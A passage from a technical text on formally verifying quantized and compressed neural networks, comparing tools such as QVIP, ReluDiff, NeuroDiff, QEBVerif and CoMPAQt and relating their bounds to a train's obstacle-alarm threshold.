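Two 8-bit chips may also need separate proofs, because the verifier has to use the same rounding rule as the chip. Suppose both chips divide a sum of 47 by 16, which gives about 2.94. If one rounds to the nearest integer, it stores 3, and if the other drops the fraction, it stores 2. Such differences probably explain the disagreements between processors in Shin's tests.

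### Verifying the quantized network directly

The most direct approach is to describe the integer network exactly and search for an input that violates the property. Henzinger and colleagues represent each stored number as a row of bits and each multiplication, rounding and clipping step as a logical rule. They give the rules to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If no input can violate the property under these rules, the property holds.

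The search is easier if the software first works out the range of values each neuron's sum can take. For example, a neuron whose sum is always negative must output zero, so the solver can ignore its other possible outputs. When Henzinger and colleagues switched off this kind of simplification, the share of handwriting tasks solved dropped from 81% to 23%.

They also prove that verifying a quantized network is harder, in theory, than verifying a real-valued one. For real-valued networks with ordinary linear properties, the problem is NP-complete. NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. For quantized networks whose properties concern individual bits, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe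 that some of those problems are much harder than any in NP.

This theorem has little bearing on an ordinary 8-bit alarm. The proof uses neurons whose bit-width grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the properties it covers are more general than those engineers usually need. At a fixed 8 bits, a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, so the search for one is still in NP. Verification is slow in practice because an 8-bit neuron's output is a staircase with up to 256 levels, while an unquantized neuron's output consists of two straight pieces.

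QVIP handles the staircase with integer programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy linear inequalities. Each level of a neuron's staircase gets a variable that is 1 if the output is at that level and 0 otherwise, so exactly one of the neuron's variables is 1. Other inequalities limit the input to the region and require a different class to win. If the inequalities have no solution, no image in the region can change the decision.

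Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the SMT-based tool of Henzinger and colleagues on 6-bit networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each task had a two-hour limit and allowed every pixel to change by at most one, two, three, or four gray levels. The table shows the share of tasks each tool solved.

| Hidden neurons | Change per pixel | SMT-based tool | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
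| 64 | 4 | 55% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 0% | 88% |
| 64 and 32 (two layers) | 1 | 42% | 100% |
| 64 and 32 (two layers) | 4 | 0% | 24% |

For the network with 64 hidden neurons, QVIP solved all 97 tasks with changes of up to four gray levels in 13 minutes altogether. A second layer of only 32 neurons made most of the corresponding tasks too hard. (Henzinger and colleagues describe the first network as already having that second layer, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.)

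A task counts as "solved" even if the tool found a counterexample rather than a proof of robustness. When Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of 30 gray levels, none of the solved tasks ended in a proof. The networks are also smaller than their reported sizes of 858 to 894 neurons suggest, because 784 of those neurons are input pixels.

QVIP can verify any property that engineers can write as linear inequalities on integers. For an alarm, they could replace "some other class wins" with "the logit is below the threshold". The solver would then search the region for an image that the compressed network misses.

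### Bounding the difference between two networks

Another approach is to compare the compressed network with the original and prove a limit on how far their outputs can differ. This does not require knowing which answers are correct.

Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting gives a loose limit on how much their outputs can differ. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The first ranges from −2.1 to 2.1 and the second from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges gives a difference of −4.1 to 4.1. But both functions receive the same x, so the true difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

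ReluDiff follows the difference through the two networks layer by layer. A very small network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 1.1a − 0.6b)

h₂ = max(0, 0.4a + 0.9b)

logit = 2.1h₁ + 0.9h₂

Rounding every weight to the nearest half gives the compressed copy:

k₁ = max(0, 1.0a − 0.5b)

k₂ = max(0, 0.5a + 1.0b)

logit = 2.0k₁ + 1.0k₂

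The compressed logit minus the original one is the sum of four terms:

2.0 × (k₁ − h₁) − 0.1 × h₁ + 1.0 × (k₂ − h₂) + 0.1 × h₂

Before negative values are set to zero, the first neuron's two versions differ by −0.1a + 0.1b, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The second neuron's versions differ by 0.1a + 0.1b, which lies between 0 and 0.2. Setting negative values to zero never moves two numbers further apart or reverses their order, so these limits still hold afterwards.

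| Term | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 × (k₁ − h₁) | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| −0.1 × h₁, where h₁ is at most 1.1 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 1.0 × (k₂ − h₂) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 × h₂, where h₂ is at most 1.3 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Change in the logit | −0.31 | 0.53 |

Subtracting the two networks' separate ranges would give −3.48 to 3.50. The true range is −0.17 to 0.36, so the bound is safe but somewhat loose. It is loose partly because it adds up extremes that cannot occur together.

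If the copy also rounds each hidden neuron's output to steps of 0.1, each output can be off by up to another 0.05. The output weights are 2.0 and 1.0, so the rounding can shift the network's output by up to 0.15 in either direction, which widens the bounds to −0.46 and 0.68.

### From a bound to a threshold

When only the weights are rounded, the bound is −0.31 to 0.53. By the same reasoning as for the margin condition, at a logit threshold of 1.39 the decision can change only for inputs with original logits between 0.86 and 1.70 (scores between about 0.70 and 0.85).

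If the same bound held for every image the camera network could receive, the engineers could calculate the most errors the compressed network could make on the 101,000 test images without running it. At worst, it would flag every clear image that the original network scored above 0.70 and miss every obstacle that the original scored below 0.85. If the scores are spread evenly within the intervals given earlier, the compressed network would produce at most about 340 false alarms and 73 misses, compared with 100 and 50 for the original.

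The engineers could also use the bound to choose a new threshold. If they raised it to a logit of 1.92, every input that set off the compressed network's alarm would also have set off the original's. The compressed network's false-positive rate therefore could not exceed the original's, whatever mixture of images the train encountered. The higher threshold would cause additional misses, which the engineers would have to measure.

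### How tight can the bounds be?

A verifier can tighten its bounds by dividing the input region and treating each part separately. In the small example, both hidden neurons are positive in both networks whenever a is at least 0.6. In that part, the difference between the outputs is exactly −0.17a + 0.45b, which lies between −0.17 and 0.35. ReluDiff searches for the input that most affects this difference and divides that input's range.

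Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, improve the bounds within each part. When a neuron may be either positive or zero, ReluDiff usually replaces its difference with two fixed numbers. NeuroDiff uses sloping limits that still depend on the inputs, and it gives some uncertain neurons their own symbols so that their errors can cancel in later layers. In a demonstration network with two hidden layers, these refinements narrowed the bound considerably:

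| Method | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Subtract two separate ranges | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Add sloping limits | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Add symbols for uncertain neurons | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 tasks covering ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and recognizing human activities from phone sensors. It proved 745 of them within 30 minutes each, while neither of two existing tools proved more than 413. For one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff handled all 42 networks in less than a minute, while one of the older tools took over six hours.

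The older tools had trouble proving even that a network was identical to itself. One ran for several hours without success, but ReluDiff proved it in less than a second.

Most ACAS Xu tasks are now within reach of these methods. In the NeuroDiff experiments, the tool proved all 143 that Paulsen and Wang list for a tolerance of 0.05, in about 35 minutes altogether. For a stricter tolerance of 0.01, it proved 138 in under five hours, including the time spent on the five it could not settle. An improved version of ReluDiff proved 91. (The text gives NeuroDiff a lead of 53 tasks, but the detailed results add up to 47.)

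Larger networks are harder to verify. For a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff proved a tolerance of 1 for 22 of 100 images when each pixel could change by three gray levels. NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to six levels. Scores in these networks usually lie between −10 and 10, so a tolerance of 1 may not rule out a changed decision in many cases.

Both studies used mild compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point weights, which rarely changes decisions, as earlier sections showed. The results show that the method works, but not that engineers can obtain useful bounds for an 8-bit integer network.

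### Rounding the activations as well

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extends the method to networks with quantized weights and activations. The tool first tracks the differences between the two networks layer by layer, which takes seconds for most networks. If that fails to prove the limit, it gives an exact description of both networks to an integer-programming solver.

The full method was run on one ACAS Xu network and four digit classifiers with up to 1,024 hidden neurons, at 4 to 10 bits. The fast step alone proved 60% of the tasks. With the solver added, and a limit of one hour per task, the method settled 89%. But some of the tolerances were very loose. For ACAS Xu they ranged from 0.05 to 0.4, and 0.4 is almost half the full range of the scores.

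The fast step's results for the ACAS Xu network show how quickly the bounds loosen as the region grows. The network has five inputs, all 8-bit integers, and a radius of 3 means that each can move up to three steps in either direction. Each column covers 25 tasks, one for each combination of five regions and five tolerances.

| Radius | Inputs in each region | Proved at 6 bits | Proved at 8 bits | Proved at 10 bits |
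|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,807 | 10 | 24 | 25 |
| 6 | 371,293 | 9 | 18 | 22 |
| 13 | 14.3 million | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 26 | 418 million | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The second column follows from the number of steps. A radius of 3 gives seven values for each of the five inputs, or 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. A much simpler method is to run both networks on every combination. At a million combinations per second, even the largest regions would take about seven minutes, and all 2⁴⁰ possible combinations would take about 13 days. An exhaustive run is itself a proof, and on the target chip it would automatically use the correct rounding rule. This method isn't feasible for images, since a single digit has 10^662 variants.

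QEBVerif bounds how much compression can change a score, but only for the class that the original network chose. That is enough for an alarm that uses a single logit. If a network picks the class with the highest or lowest score, engineers also need bounds on the competing scores, because one of them could move enough to change the decision.

### A guarantee for every possible input

The tools described so far usually cover small regions around particular inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, instead look for a guarantee that holds for every input a network can receive.

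Their tool, CoMPAQt, looks for the largest lead with which the quantized network chooses an answer that the original would not. Any decision with a larger lead must agree with the original. If this limit is 1.5 for "obstacle", for example, and the quantized network scores "obstacle" 2.0 higher than "clear track", the original would also have chosen "obstacle".

The same idea works for an alarm threshold. If the camera network has separate logits for the two classes, a score of 0.80 means the "obstacle" logit is 1.39 higher than the other. Adding 1.39 to the other logit therefore reduces the threshold test to checking which logit is larger.

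An exact description of an 8-bit neuron would need ten yes/no variables, eight for the steps in its output and two for clipping. CoMPAQt replaces the stepped output with a sloping band that extends half a step on either side, which needs at most two such variables. It also bounds the difference between corresponding neurons in the original and compressed networks. The guarantee remains true under these approximations, though it may be weaker than necessary.

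The table shows, for each network, how often the 8-bit version agreed with the original on test data and the share of test inputs for which CoMPAQt guaranteed agreement. The fully connected networks have two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

| Network | Agreement at 8 bits | Guaranteed at 8 bits | Guaranteed at 12 bits | Guaranteed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, fully connected | 98.7% | 64.1% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
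| Credit default, convolutional | 99.5% | 75.3% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Digits, fully connected | 98.7% | 14.0% | 91.0% | 99.4% |
| Digits, convolutional | 99.0% | 15.0% | 94.9% | 99.6% |

Calculating a limit usually took 30 to 90 minutes. For digits, the gap between actual and guaranteed agreement at 8 bits is very large because the limit has to cover every possible grayscale image, including those that look nothing like a digit, and a single unusual image can determine it.

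Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the limits while the network is running. Their system tries the 8-bit version first and accepts its answer if the lead is large enough. Otherwise it tries 12 bits, then 16 and finally the original. The result always matches the original network's decision, so in any weather, its false-positive and miss rates equal the original's.

On average, this took about twice as much multiplication as the 8-bit network alone and less than a quarter as much as the original. But an alarm has to meet its deadline even in the worst case, and by their measure, an image that needs all four versions takes 1.8 times as much computation as running the original from the start. The method also needs hardware that can run every version, which excludes chips that accept only 8-bit integers.

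Disagreements between a compressed network and the original can build up when the network's decisions affect its later inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen trained smaller ACAS Xu networks with two layers of 25 neurons and used them to simulate flights. They report that an 8-bit network could choose a path more than 13 miles from the original's, while the corrected system followed the original path exactly. One changed turn puts the aircraft in a different position, so the next decision starts from different distances and angles.

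The guarantee applies to the arithmetic that CoMPAQt describes, which rounds weights and activations but not biases or sums. A chip that also rounds the sums would need a new calculation. A compressed network that copies the original's decisions also copies its mistakes, so the guarantee is only as useful as the evidence about the original network.

### Reusing an earlier proof

If engineers have proved a property of the original network, they may be able to combine that proof with a limit on how much compression changes the output. Suppose they proved that the original logit is at least 1.75 for every image in a region around the pallet. If compression can lower it by at most 0.31, the compressed logit is at least 1.44, which is still above the threshold of 1.39. If they had proved only 1.50, the combined limit would be 1.19, and they would not know whether the compressed network raises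 the alarm.

Zhang and colleagues considered this two-step approach when they developed QVIP but rejected it for two reasons. The tools for comparing networks at the time were incomplete, so they could fail even when the compressed network was robust. The compressed network can also have a property that the original lacks, and a proof about the original cannot show that. QEBVerif later removed the first obstacle in principle, because its second step is exact, but the second objection still applies.

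A verifier could also start from the earlier proof's division of the region and recheck each part with the compressed network's weights. If the proof fails on a part, the verifier only has to divide that part further. Reusing the division could help because finding a good one can take most of the work. For one set of ACAS Xu tasks, an older tool needed more than 66 million subregions, while ReluDiff needed about 66,000.

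Reusing the old division into subregions should work better after fine quantization than after pruning. On the 8-bit grid from the first section, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.0039, whereas pruning a weight of 0.30 moves it by the full 0.30. When the changes are small, most neurons that were always positive or always zero in a subregion will stay that way. Pruning also removes terms from the calculation, which can make some neurons easier to analyze, but retraining may cancel that advantage by changing all the remaining weights.

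Paulsen and Wang note that NeuroDiff can compare pruned networks if the removed weights are kept as zeros. They did not test this, and the example above suggests that the bounds would be wider for pruned networks than for networks with 16-bit weights.

### Certificates with a stated probability

When a network is too large for a proof, engineers can accept a guarantee that allows a small share of exceptions. They draw random inputs from the region, run both networks and count the disagreements. If 2,995 independent inputs produce none, the formula from the section on testing gives 95% confidence that the networks disagree on less than 0.1% of the region. The number of inputs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, though larger networks take longer to run.

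The 95% accounts for chance in which inputs the engineers happened to draw. The 0.1% is a share of the inputs, and its meaning depends on how the engineers drew them. If they changed each pixel at random by up to three gray levels, it is a share of all such random changes. Most of these images look like the original with faint static, so the figure doesn't measure how the network handles rain, headlights or a different pallet.

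Random sampling can also miss a rare group of inputs on which the networks always disagree. Jia and Rinard constructed their counterexamples through a deliberate search, and random sampling might never have found them. A proof rules out such inputs within the region it covers, so it is better suited to protecting against an attacker.

### Why small regions give no false-alarm rate

Suppose the engineers managed to prove that, for each of the 99,900 clear images that scored below the threshold, no image within three gray levels of it would make the compressed camera network set off the alarm. They would still not know the false-positive rate in service. A second later, the train has moved and most pixels have changed by much more than three gray levels, so the new image almost certainly lies outside every region they verified.

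Such proofs do show that slight sensor noise cannot flip those particular decisions. This is evidence of stability, a property EASA asks applicants to verify. It is most useful for a few critical scenes, such as a person lying between the rails.

A guarantee for all inputs is much more useful for the risk assessment, because the assessment can then use the original network's error rates for the compressed one. But CoMPAQt's fully connected digit classifiers have only about 42,000 weights. ResNet-18 has nearly 280 times as many, and a camera image has far more pixels than a digit image. The largest networks in the studies of small regions have about four million weights.

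Engineers may get more from formal methods by applying them to a smaller part of the system. A train might have a second network that combines the camera network's score, the distance measured by the LiDAR and the train's speed. If each is an 8-bit number, there are only 16.8 million combinations. The engineers could test all of them on the target chip and list those where compression changes the braking decision.
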